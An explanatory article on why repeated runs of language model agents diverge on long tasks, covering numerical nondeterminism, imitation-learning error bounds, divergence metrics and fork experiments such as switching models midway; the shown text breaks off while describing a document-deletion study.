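# How repeated runs of a language model agent diverge over long tasks

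## What does it mean for two runs of the same agent to diverge?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it scores every token that could come next, and a decoding procedure picks one. The process then repeats with that token added to the sequence. A chatbot stops when its reply is complete, but in a language model agent, a surrounding program called the scaffold executes any command in the reply and gives the model the result as more text. People use agents to repair software, search the web and handle customer requests, and one task can take hundreds of these exchanges.

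An agent given the same task twice will usually produce two different records of its work. Often the records differ only in phrasing, but sometimes one attempt succeeds and the other fails. People who rely on agents for long tasks worry that small differences and mistakes compound, so that these tasks fail more often, or less predictably, than the error rate on single steps would suggest. Testing whether this happens requires an exact definition of a run and of the ways two runs can differ.

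### The agent loop

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, number the steps of a run from 1 to K. At step k the model receives a context Cₖ, which holds the instructions, the task and everything that has happened so far. From it the model generates a response Gₖ. The response may contain reasoning, ordinary prose and a tool call, that is, a structured request such as "run this shell command" or "look up order A173". The scaffold finds the tool call and executes it in the environment, which may be a file system, a database, a website or a simulated user. The environment returns an observation Rₖ: a list of files, say, or an error message. The scaffold then appends both pieces, so that the next context is

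Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ⊕ Gₖ ⊕ Rₖ

where ⊕ means joining end to end. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps. The ordered record of the whole run is its trajectory:

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

These formulas hold for scaffolds that only add to the context. Many production systems also compress or summarise older material to save space, so their models work from less than the full trajectory.

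Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the process as two nested loops. The inner loop adds tokens one at a time until a response is complete. The outer loop turns the response into an action, collects the observation and updates the agent's state. They write the observation as O = ℰ(A; E), where A is the action and E is the state of the environment when the action arrives. The formula includes E because the same database query can return different results on different days.

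### Two runs on one Django task

Django is a Python framework for building websites, and its Paginator class splits a long list into pages. One request to the project was to let programmers loop over a Paginator with Python's ordinary syntax, which requires adding a short method called `__iter__`. This task is part of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such software issues that uses automated tests to check whether the agent's change works. Bjarnason and colleagues gave it to Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model, in a minimal scaffold of their own. They set the temperature to 0, so the decoder always took the highest-scoring token.

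Two of the runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, in which the model restated the task and noted that it had to find the class. They diverged at token 94, where run 1 continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and run 2 continued with "Let me check the Django source code". These phrases mean nearly the same thing, but the tool calls that followed were different. Both runs used the same search program, but run 1 searched a single file, `django/core/paginator.py`, while run 2 searched the whole directory `django/core/`. Run 1 had guessed the right file, but it then inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the tests failed. Run 2 explored more of the code, put the method in the right place, and passed the tests.

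So two runs with identical settings and the decoder's randomness switched off can have opposite results, and the first difference between them can be a phrase that seems unimportant. Bjarnason and colleagues interpret the two runs as showing a causal chain from phrase to search to strategy to outcome. That is plausible, but two runs are not enough to establish it. Run 1 had already found the correct file when it made its fatal mistake, and another run with the same opening phrase might have inserted the method correctly. Testing the causal claim would require restarting the run at token 94 many times with each phrase and comparing the success rates.

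One pair also can't show how often this happens. Bjarnason and colleagues picked it as a case study from 60,000 recorded runs, and a pair with opposite outcomes makes a better case study than a pair that diverges at token 94 but in which both runs succeed.

### Wording, actions and outcomes

The two Django runs differed in what the model wrote, what the agent did, and how the task ended. Runs can also differ in wording but not in actions, or in actions but not in outcome. Suppose a customer wants a refund on order A173. In one run, a support agent writes "I'll look up the order", in another it writes "Let me check the purchase first", and in both it calls the lookup tool with A173. So far only the wording differs. If the agent then reads the refund policy before the payment history in one run and after it in the other, but issues the refund in both, the actions differ too, but the customer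 gets the same result.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks involving things like contacts, calendars and email. Final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the runs had called the same tools in the same order. Variation in the arguments passed to the tools, such as a date or a search phrase, had no significant correlation with correctness, but variation in which tools were called did. When repeated runs called nearly the same tools in the same order, 90.2% of them were correct, compared with 61.2% when the sequences varied more.

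That gap need not mean that switching tools causes failure, since a hard or vague task could produce both. Whether a difference in arguments is harmless probably depends on the task. Many of Yagubyan's differences were as slight as "Alice" for "alice" in a search that ignores capitals, and even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls. Hydari and Iqbal describe a more consequential difference, between a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" and one that selects "active" or "pending". Only one argument differs, but the queries return different sets of customers.

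The person measuring therefore partly decides what counts as a different action. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on diagnosing bugs in distributed systems, compares the first five shell commands of repeated runs, so even a reordered flag counts as a divergence. It also compares the first source file that each run reads or searches. This second measure is more informative about the diagnosis, because a run that begins in a different part of the code may later argue for a different explanation of the bug. Neither measure records whether the diagnosis was correct.

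The "first divergence point" of two runs also depends on the definition used. Bjarnason and colleagues place it at the first token that differs between the trajectories. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, places it at the first step where the runs take different actions. Two runs can differ at token 5 and still issue identical commands for ten steps. Mehta points out that two runs can also reach the same final answer through different sequences of tools.

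### Where first differences come from

The most familiar source is sampling. The model's scores z become probabilities through the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature, and the decoder draws a token at random according to them. Hydari and Iqbal work through a support agent with four candidate tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request. With their scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, the lookup has a probability of 64% at T = 1. It rises to 87% at T = 0.5 and falls to 45% at T = 2. Two independent draws from these probabilities would disagree about 53% of the time at T = 1 and 24% of the time at T = 0.5. Most tokens in a real response are far less open than this, but there are many of them. If each carried only a 1% chance of a mismatch, two runs would part within 100 tokens about 63% of the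 time.

Runs can still differ at temperature 0, even though the model no longer draws tokens at random. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Computing a model's scores takes vast numbers of additions. Researchers disagree about why their order would change between two identical requests. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, point to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, released by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, rejects that explanation, because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gave exactly the same bits each time. It attributes the change to batching. A server processes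 several users' requests together, and its routines choose an order of addition that suits the size of the batch, so other users' traffic alters the last digits of everyone's scores.

A difference in the last digits can change which token a model picks when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two answers to one question that were identical up to a certain token. At that point, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines that keep the order of addition fixed at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.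 These routines were slower, and a test workload on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. Yuan and colleagues found that computing in 32-bit rather than 16-bit numbers also removes nearly all of the variation. The problem persists in ordinary use, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes prompts that yield different tokens when run alone and in a batch.

Numerical noise almost certainly caused the two Django runs to diverge. The decoder was not sampling, and at token 94 of the first response the agent had not yet called a tool, so the environment had returned nothing that could differ. To measure how much of this noise usually reaches an agent's actions, researchers can copy a run and continue it with nothing changed.

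Later in a run, the environment can also cause divergence. Web pages change between runs, services respond differently and data from earlier sessions lingers, which is why *Grounded Scaling* (2026) classes several standard agent benchmarks as partly random. Commercial websites also limit request rates and run experiments that show different visitors different pages. Fixing the random seed prevents none of this. Because the trajectory includes the environment's tokens, two runs can first diverge at a timestamp in a command's output, even though the model has so far produced identical text in both. Runs that take exactly the same actions can also have different outcomes, as when two runs try to book the same flight and only one seat is left. *Grounded Scaling* calls such randomness catastrophic for agents with multi-step plans, but its evidence is largely the gap between what models achieve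 in a single exchange and what agents achieve on whole tasks, and that gap has other possible causes. To prevent the environment from causing differences between runs, Yagubyan used simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, and Mehta had the agents search a fixed collection of documents.

### What the loop adds to a single piece of text

Even without tools, each token a model writes becomes part of the context for the next. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, the choice between them can therefore lead a long answer to a different conclusion. Yuan and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at temperature 0, with no tools, and varied only the batch size and the type and number of graphics processors. Across the twelve configurations, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

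An agent's choices, however, also determine what information it receives next. Two attempts at a mathematics problem may take different approaches, but both have the whole problem available throughout. In the Django task, by contrast, run 1's context held matches from one file after the first search, while run 2's held matches from a directory. Run 1 could not obtain the lines of code it had never requested just by reasoning further. It could have obtained them with another search, but whether an agent makes that search also depends on what its context contains.

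Some actions also change the environment permanently. Sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file can't be undone the way a model can retract a wrong sentence, so it alters the conditions for every later step, and sometimes for later runs. Mehta notes that repeated runs are no longer independent if they share a database that earlier runs have modified. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) tested coding agents on 50 web projects of 20 tasks each, in which every task builds on the code from the previous ones. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, which Yang and colleagues attribute partly to this dependence between tasks. The benchmark's rules strengthen the dependence, because an agent that fails a task twice forfeits all the remaining tasks in the project.

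Two runs can diverge many times without either making an error that would cause the task to fail. The per-step error rate is the probability that a given step contains such an error. In the Django pair, the runs took different actions at the first search, but run 1's search was reasonable and found the right file. Run 1 made the error at a later step, when it put the method in the wrong place.

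## How can an environment's replies enlarge a small difference, or erase it?

Two runs that take different actions can converge again. For example, two support agents that read the same documents in a different order can still issue the same refund. But if only one of them sends an email, the runs remain different. How far runs drift apart over a long task depends on how often they diverge and how often they converge again.

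### A two-state model

Suppose that at every step two runs of a task are either matched or parted. Matched runs part with probability s, and parted runs rejoin with probability m. If d(t) is the chance that the pair is parted after t steps, then

d(t+1) = d(t)(1 − m) + (1 − d(t))s

The first term covers pairs that were already apart and stayed apart, and the second covers pairs that have just separated. Starting from identical runs, d(t) rises towards s/(s + m), the level at which as many pairs rejoin as separate.

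If s = 0.05, matched runs stay together for 20 steps on average. With m = 0.2, a separation lasts five steps on average, and the share of runs that are apart levels off at 0.20. It nearly reaches that level within ten steps, so runs of 500 steps are about as likely to end apart as runs of 20. With m = 0, the share is 0.40 after ten steps and 0.92 after 50, and it keeps approaching 1. Raising m to 0.02 only lowers the share after 50 steps to 0.70.

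This model is only an illustration with invented numbers. It gives every pair of runs the same s and m at every step, but two runs that have just opened different files probably rejoin more easily than two that have spent forty steps writing different programs. The model also leaves out whether runs succeed, and two runs may both succeed after parting or make the same mistake while they match.

The value of m depends on what counts as rejoining. If whole trajectories must become identical again, m is zero under a scaffold that only adds to the context, because every earlier difference stays there. The environments can become identical again, for example when two runs arrive at the same version of a file through different edits. The agents may then choose the same next action too, as long as the old differences in their contexts no longer affect the choice. Rejoining in the model is best understood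 as requiring both identical environments and the same next action.

### Features of the environment that change s and m

Repeatable reads raise m because a run that searched too narrowly can search again. Tests also raise m, but only for mistakes they detect. After a misplaced edit, a test suite returns an error, often with a line number, and an agent that fixes the mistake may end up with the same code as a run that never made it. A task with a single correct end state, such as one particular booking in an airline's database, also brings successful runs together, though failed runs can end in many different states.

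A high m can come with a lower success rate. For example, a misleading error message can lead every run to the same wrong file, which makes the runs more alike but less likely to succeed.

Irreversible writes set m to zero for everything that depends on them. A search engine whose results change from hour to hour raises s, because two runs can send the same query and read different evidence. A user who reacts can have both effects. Benchmarks often use a second language model to play the user, and its answer may change with the phrasing of a question. Two runs that word the same question differently can then receive different facts, even if the difference in wording would never change a database's reply. The user also remembers the conversation, so the agent can correct a false promise but can't remove it.

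Recovery also depends on the agent, because the environment can only make it possible. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a software task in which a weaker model spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The researchers then switched to a stronger model, kept the history, and did not tell the new model that another had produced it. The stronger model found the bug, wrote and tested a patch, and solved the task. The run was therefore still recoverable after those 29 turns, although the weaker model had not recovered it. Open-source models in the same project often fell into loops of reading files chunk after chunk, sometimes until time ran out. An agent in such a loop has an m close to zero even if every file it needs is one command away.

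### The cost of leaving familiar ground

A classical result from imitation learning shows how much depends on recovering from errors. In imitation learning, a program (the learner) studies recordings of an expert, such as a person playing a racing game, and tries to choose the same actions. The recordings contain only situations the expert got into, so if the expert never drove at the edge of the track, a learner that drifts there has no example to follow. This mismatch between the states in training and the states in use is usually called covariate shift.

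Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Let e be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits, and let each step cost something between 0 and 1. If the errors are spread evenly, the learner has left the expert's path by step t with a probability of at most et. In the worst case, every step from then on costs the full 1. The expected extra cost is then at most e(1 + 2 + … + T), or about eT²/2. Errors that are concentrated at the start can cost more, but the total always satisfies

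J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + eT²

where J is the expected total cost over T steps.

Some problems really do produce quadratic growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and uses its own last output as input. The expected number of mistakes is

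T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1))/(4e) + 1/2

The two-state model gives exactly this formula if s and m both equal e and d(t) is summed over T steps. A wrong output leads to more wrong outputs until a second slip happens to reverse the first. For small e, the number of wrong outputs at first grows like eT²/2, but on very long sequences about half of all outputs are wrong.

Ross and colleagues also proved a bound that grows only in proportion to T. Imagine a run in which the learner takes the first t steps and the expert finishes the task. Moving the handover one step later replaces one expert action with one learner action. If the two actions agree, nothing changes. If they differ, the replacement adds at most u, the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause when the expert acts from then on. It takes T such replacements to turn a run by the expert into a run by the learner, so

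J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + euT

Here e must be the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself. If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the loss is of order eT. But u rises to about T if a single wrong action spoils everything after it, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

In the two-state model, u corresponds closely to 1/m, the average length of a separation. According to Ross and colleagues, u is of order 1/(1 − exp(−δ)) if the effect of a wrong start fades exponentially at rate δ. In the two-state model, the effect is multiplied by 1 − m at each step when the expert is in control, so this expression equals 1/m. Suppose a learner leaves the expert's path with probability 0.01 per step. If it never returns, it spends on average 10.9 of 50 steps off the path and 37.2 of 100, so doubling the length more than triples the loss. If it returns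 with probability 0.2 per step, it spends on average 2.2 of 50 steps off the path and 4.6 of 100, so doubling the length roughly doubles the loss.

Even when mistakes are recoverable, the linear bound holds only if the learner also has a low error rate after it has gone wrong. It does not learn this from recordings of an expert who never goes wrong. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an algorithm in which the learner acts, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each state the learner reached, and those answers are added to the training data.

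### From imitation to agents

These bounds are for the worst case, and a typical learner may lose less. They also assume that losses add up step by step, but most agent benchmarks are not scored that way. A software task, for example, ends in a pass or a fail, and a failed run scores zero however many of its steps went wrong. If a deterministic expert always solves the task, the learner can fail only if it departs from the expert at some step, and the probability of that is at most eT. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a general bound on the loss of order eTR, where R is the range of the total reward. This bound is quadratic in T if every step earns a reward, since R then equals T, and linear if only the result counts, since R is then 1.

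The quadratic bound is therefore weak evidence that success rates collapse on long tasks. With e = 0.01 and T = 50, the learner's failure rate can be at most 50%, while independent errors at each step would already give about 40% if every error were fatal. For the success rate to drop much faster than that, e would have to be higher on longer tasks. This e is also broader than the per-step error rate, because it counts every departure from the expert, including harmless ones.

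Foster and colleagues argue that quadratic growth is avoidable even when every step earns a reward. The older analysis treats e as given, while they ask how small training can make it. Their learner minimises the logarithmic loss, also used to train language models, which is higher when the learner gives the expert's action less probability. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the learner uses one set of parameters for all steps. Then the reward the learner loses relative to the expert, after n demonstrations, grows in proportion to T when every step earns a reward, and does not depend on T when the total reward has a fixed range. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, learners trained this way did no worse at longer horizons, relative to the range of the reward. The proof assumes that some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. If the expert acts at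 random, quadratic growth can return unless a condition similar to recoverability holds.

Applying any of this to language model agents requires defining a state. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the whole interaction history. Lauffer and colleagues point out that an agent can then reach unfamiliar states in two ways. It can change the codebase into something no expert would have produced, or it can write reasoning and commands unlike an expert's, even if it leaves the files untouched. The second way resembles self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context already contains errors it made.

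Lauffer and colleagues converted trajectories into numerical vectors and found that the gap between student and expert widened as a trajectory went on. They also trained models on runs that the student began and the expert finished. These models solved 13 to 14% more tasks on SWE-bench Verified, in relative terms, than models trained on the expert's runs alone. That fits the theory, since the training data now included states that the student gets into. This is indirect evidence about repeated runs, though, because a student's runs can all drift away from the expert's in the same way. The theory fits agents trained with reinforcement learning less well. As Li and colleagues note, these agents train on their own runs, so they have already met many of the states their mistakes lead to.

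### Is the divergence chaotic?

Chaos is a stricter idea than an early mistake with large consequences. In a chaotic system, two trajectories that start a tiny distance δ(0) apart separate exponentially:

δ(t) ≈ δ(0) exp(λt)

The rate λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. If λ is 0.1 per step, a difference of one millionth grows to 1 in about 138 steps. Making the initial difference a thousand times smaller delays this by only 69 steps. If agents behaved like this, better numerical precision would delay their divergence only slightly.

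The definition assumes a fixed rule that turns each state into the next, and arbitrarily small differences between states. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) writes a loop in the required form, aₜ₊₁ = F(aₜ), where F puts the last output into a prompt template and calls the model again. An agent with tools also receives replies from the environment, so its last output alone doesn't determine the next one. A sampled model isn't a fixed rule either, unless F includes the random numbers used in sampling.

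Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for Lyapunov exponents in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that always took the highest-scoring token and used no tools. They added a very small random vector to the numerical form of the prompt and tracked the model's internal states as it wrote. In about 90% of pairs, the two texts were identical at first, and the internal difference sometimes shrank, which makes the measured exponent negative. When the difference eventually became large enough to change one token, it jumped and soon levelled off. The thousand answers about Richard Feynman followed the same pattern, staying identical for 102 tokens before they split.

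An exponential curve fitted these jumps poorly. Jaca and colleagues concluded that the discreteness of tokens prevents a reliable estimate of a global exponent, so they used the number of tokens before the first mismatch instead. They nevertheless interpret the results as signs of chaos, partly because components inside the network amplify small disturbances. That may be right for the internal states, but two different texts must differ by at least one token, so the text has no long stretch of growth from which to measure a rate. Differences between internal states also have a lower limit, because the model computes in 16-bit numbers, and the disturbances they used were about as large as the rounding steps of those numbers.

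Distance curves are also hard to interpret because the usual measures for comparing texts have a maximum, so the distance stops growing once two texts are about unrelated things. Chaos in a bounded space would produce a curve that rises quickly and then flattens, but so does the two-state model, which has no amplification. In that model, d(t) grows by about s per step while it is small, so its early growth is linear.

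Sampling makes the comparison with chaotic systems even harder. Exact copies of a chaotic system stay identical because there is no difference to grow, but exact copies of a sampled agent soon diverge because each draws new random numbers at every token. A widening gap between two agent runs may therefore be mostly new noise. Early divergence alone does not show that an initial difference is growing exponentially. To show that, an experiment would have to remove or match the noise, vary the size of the initial difference, and find that the time to divergence changes with the logarithm of that size.

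In one experiment, Jaca and colleagues restricted the model so that each token could draw only on the previous w tokens. When w was very small but above 1, the texts from the original and disturbed prompts diverged almost at once. When w was large, they diverged consistently but later. At intermediate values they never diverged, because the model wrote enough identical tokens to fill the window and could no longer draw on the disturbed prompt. By analogy, a scaffold that summarises old material might erase some differences between runs if the summaries come out alike, but this would need testing with real agents.

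### Recursive Semantic Divergence

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, propose a measure that avoids exponents and adds up disagreements between actions instead. They compare two actions with a language model, which decides whether the actions are equivalent (a difference of 0), contradictory (1) or somewhere in between (0.5). Calling this difference D, they define the distance between two histories h and h′ as

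U(hₜ, h′ₜ) = E[D(aₜ, a′ₜ)] + γ · E[U(hₜ₊₁, h′ₜ₊₁)]

The first term is the expected difference between the next two actions. The second is the expected distance between the histories that follow, reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The environment's replies have no term of their own and count only when they change what the agents do later. If both runs start from the same history h, the formula unrolls into the Recursive Semantic Divergence (RSD) of that history:

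RSD(h) = U(h, h) = E[D(a₀, a′₀) + γD(a₁, a′₁) + γ²D(a₂, a′₂) + …]

The score is 0 if the agent always takes equivalent actions, and it can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). At a score of 0.1, two runs contradict each other at the next step at most 10% of the time, and the agent has at least an 80% chance of choosing an action from one particular group of equivalent actions.

The recursion comes from bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if they give the same immediate reward and lead to equivalent states. In 2004, Ferns and colleagues turned this into a distance by adding the difference in immediate reward to the discounted distance between the possible next states, paired to make the total as small as possible. Under that pairing, every state is at distance 0 from itself, so the distance doesn't reflect that an agent might behave differently on two runs from the same point. In 2021, Castro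 and colleagues replaced the pairing with independent random draws, mainly because this is easier to compute. With independent draws, a state can also have a positive distance to itself if its future is uncertain. RSD uses this self-distance, but replaces the difference in reward with the difference between actions. Abichandani and colleagues train a neural network to estimate it from recorded runs, and also use the estimate as a reward in fine-tuning.

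The discount matters a great deal for long tasks. With γ = 0.8, the value Abichandani and colleagues use, a disagreement ten steps ahead counts about a tenth as much as one now. Suppose runs in the two-state model contradict each other whenever they are parted. With s = 0.05, RSD is then 0.63 with rejoining (m = 0.2) and 1.04 without it (m = 0), out of a maximum of 5. After 50 steps, the parted shares are 0.20 and 0.92, so RSD greatly understates how different the two environments become.

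RSD also misses some cases where runs rejoin, because it only compares actions at the same position. In an example from Abichandani and colleagues, one run books a hotel and then a flight, another books them in the reverse order, and both then confirm. The first two pairs of actions count as contradictions and the last as equivalent, which gives 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8, although both customers have the same trip. One extra lookup early in a run could put it one position behind the other for the rest of the task. The classifier is also strict, labelling all 695 sampled pairs of calls to different tools as contradictory.

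Abichandani and colleagues compared runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two benchmarks, with eight runs on each of eight tasks. The divergence score was 0.873 on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the agent talks to a simulated customer, and 0.672 on ToolSandbox, a collection of general tasks such as managing a calendar. They attribute the higher score to small early differences that cascade through a conversation. A customer who reacts to the agent would have that effect, but ToolSandbox is conversational too, and the benchmarks differ in their tools and subject matter. An extra question from the customer would also shift all later actions out of position, raising the score even if the runs then took the same actions.

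## What happens when a run is copied midway and continued with one change?

When two complete runs end differently, as the two Django runs did, it is hard to tell which of their many differences mattered. A fork removes much of this ambiguity. The experimenter picks a step in a recorded run, restores the environment to its state at that step, gives the agent the history up to then, and lets it continue with one thing changed. The two runs are identical up to that step, so any later difference comes from the change or from chance.

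Control forks measure the part due to chance. They continue from the same step with nothing changed. If D is a measure of how far a fork departs from the original run, then

effect of the change = E[D in changed forks] − E[D in control forks]

The change's effect on success rate can be estimated the same way, by subtracting the control forks' success rate from that of the changed forks. One changed fork and one control fork can differ by luck, so the comparison needs many forks of each kind.

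Few studies of why agents fail copy a run midway and continue it with one change, according to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026). A common substitute is to have a language model read the record of a failed run and name the step that caused the failure. One such method, AgentLocate, defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome, but its judge reasons about the correction without trying it. Rerunning the whole task with the correction is not much better, because the new run may diverge for unrelated reasons, as *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out. The method in that paper keeps the run fixed up to one decision, edits what the model sees there, and samples the next action several times with and without the edit. This takes little compute, but it can't show whether a difference in the next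 action lasts.

A continued run can succeed by chance, and researchers have several ways to account for this. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a model diagnoses a failed run by naming one step and a better action for it. The agent then continues from that action several times, and the diagnosis's score is the fraction of continuations that succeed. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes the placebos in this design, which are forks that repeat the original action. Without them, a diagnosis could get credit for a success that a plain retry would also have achieved.

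Another approach is to reduce the chance variation. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) samples different actions at the fork but sets the temperature to 0 afterwards, which still leaves numerical noise. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) reuses the original run's random numbers. Its decoder adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, which is equivalent to ordinary sampling, so the saved numbers can be reused after the prompt changes. Chance does not always affect the conclusion. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) repeated two alternative continuations five times each, and the better choice changed at 4.2% of the tested points in one simulated environment and 8.3% in another.

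### Switching models midway

Some systems try to save money by sending each step of an agent's work to the cheapest model that seems good enough. Developers usually test these systems on recorded runs, which assumes that the rest of a record stays valid after a different model takes over. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, tested this assumption with forks. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and the agents used a simple scaffold that lets a model issue shell commands, with a limit of 50 steps and a context of 28,000 tokens. The two models were the 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, both at temperature 0.

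One model first worked on each task until its run ended. Gonuguntla then forked the run at 30% and at 70% of its length. Each fork started in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment, where a program re-executed every command recorded before the fork. The continuing model received the recorded messages, so it saw exactly what the original model had seen. At each point, one fork switched to the other model and a control fork kept the original.

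Return codes, which indicate whether a command succeeded, suggest that the rebuilding worked well. All but one of the 11,702 re-executed commands gave the same return code as before, and 707 of 708 forks matched on every command. Matching codes don't prove that the files and printed output were identical. But a hidden mismatch could also have affected the control forks, so it would tend to raise the measured chance variation along with the measured effect of the switch.

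Six batches of 30 tasks gave 717 scored pairs, each pairing a fork with the remainder of the original run. Gonuguntla counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of commands into the other, then divided by the length of the longer list. This edit distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 when no commands match. Two commands counted as a match only if they were identical character for character.

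| Original model | Fork point | Edit distance, switched | Edit distance, control | Any command differs, switched | Any command differs, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 30% | 0.94 | 0.67 | 100% | 96% |
| 4B | 70% | 0.75 | 0.49 | 99% | 90% |
| 14B | 30% | 0.90 | 0.23 | 98% | 53% |
| 14B | 70% | 0.61 | 0.16 | 83% | 50% |

Forks that switched models departed further from the original run than their controls in every row, and the 95% confidence interval for each difference excludes zero. At the early fork, the first command already differed from the original in 74% of switches from the small model to the large one and 77% of switches from the large model to the small one, compared with 35% and 6% of the matching controls.

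Late forks diverged less than early ones. Gonuguntla attributes this to the work the new model inherits in the files, but that can't be the whole explanation, because late control forks also diverged less, and any late fork has fewer steps in which to diverge. After subtracting the controls' divergence, the effect of switching to the small model fell from 0.66 for early forks to 0.45 for late ones, while the effect of switching to the large model barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.25. The second comparison is distorted because the small model's early controls had already diverged by 0.67, and the distance can't exceed 1. As a share of the largest possible increase over the controls, the effect of switching fell from over 80% to about half in both directions.

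Switching the model is also a large and lasting change, since the new model makes every later decision. The extra distance therefore doesn't show that a small difference grew. The control forks are better evidence of whether small differences grow, because they start with only tiny numerical differences.

Once two runs issued different commands, they seem to have rarely returned to the same ones. In the early control forks of the small model, on average 27% of the original's remaining commands came before the first difference. If two runs of equal length never matched again after that point, their edit distance would be about 0.73. The measured average was 0.67. For the large model, the distance would be 0.26 without any later matches, and the measured average was 0.23. In the two-state model of parting and rejoining, this would mean a low chance of rejoining. But the measure is strict, and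 unequal lengths also raise the distance, so the runs may have converged on similar work more often than on the same commands.

### How much do unchanged forks differ?

At temperature 0, 90 to 96% of the small model's control forks departed from the original run, compared with about half of the large model's. Gonuguntla attributes this mainly to how a server ran the models. Both were quantised, meaning their numbers were compressed to save memory, but the small model used the FP8 format and the large one used the AWQ method.

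The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the server never ran the same model in both formats. The small model may have had more near-ties between tokens, so the same amount of numerical noise would have changed its choices more often. The forks also started from different histories, since each model had produced its own original runs. Running both models in both formats, from the same histories, would show how much each factor contributes.

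The large model's control forks, which Gonuguntla calls near-identical to the originals, matched them more closely on average in their command lists than in their finished work. The agent's final product is a patch, a file listing its changes to the code. Among pairs where at least one run produced a patch, the original's and control's patches had an average similarity of 0.53 for the large model and 0.31 for the small one, on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures do not measure differences in success, because two different patches can both be correct.

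### Why so few outcomes changed

Five of the 358 switched forks ended with a different result from the original run, compared with none of the 359 control forks. Switching to the large model produced three successes on two tasks that the small model had failed. Switching to the small model produced two failures, one at each fork point, on a task that the large model had solved. Both control forks for that task succeeded.

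The control forks are a weak test of whether chance can change an agent's success as well as its actions. The base agents solved only 0 to 3% of their tasks, at most one in each batch of 30. Nearly every control fork therefore continued a failing run with a model that nearly always failed, so outcomes had almost no room to change. Tight limits may partly explain the low solve rates. In one batch, the large model used up its 50 steps without submitting a solution on 24 of 30 tasks.

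The five changes are also weak evidence that switching matters more than chance. If a change were equally likely in either kind of fork, all five would occur in switched forks about one time in 32. That figure assumes the changes are independent, which they are not, because they came from only three tasks.

Gonuguntla also tried to predict the outcome of each switch from records alone, by assuming that the switched run would end the same way as the new model's own complete run. These predictions were right 97 to 100% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. They missed all three successful switches and predicted two successes that did not occur.

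Measuring effects on outcomes requires an agent that sometimes succeeds. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) uses attempts by far stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and identifies points where a passing and a failing attempt took different directions. But it pairs attempts that the agents made separately, rather than copying one attempt at the decision point and continuing it both ways. Such pairs can help identify which decisions to test, but they can't separate the effect of a decision from the effects of everything else that differed between the attempts.

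### Deleting one document

Hiding one piece of information is a smaller change than using a new model. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) did this in *Bridge Evidence* with a search agent built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agent answered questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It could search up to four times and saw at most ten passages after each search. For each passage the agent had read across 1,000 questions, the researchers deleted that passage from the search results and let the agent continue from that step.

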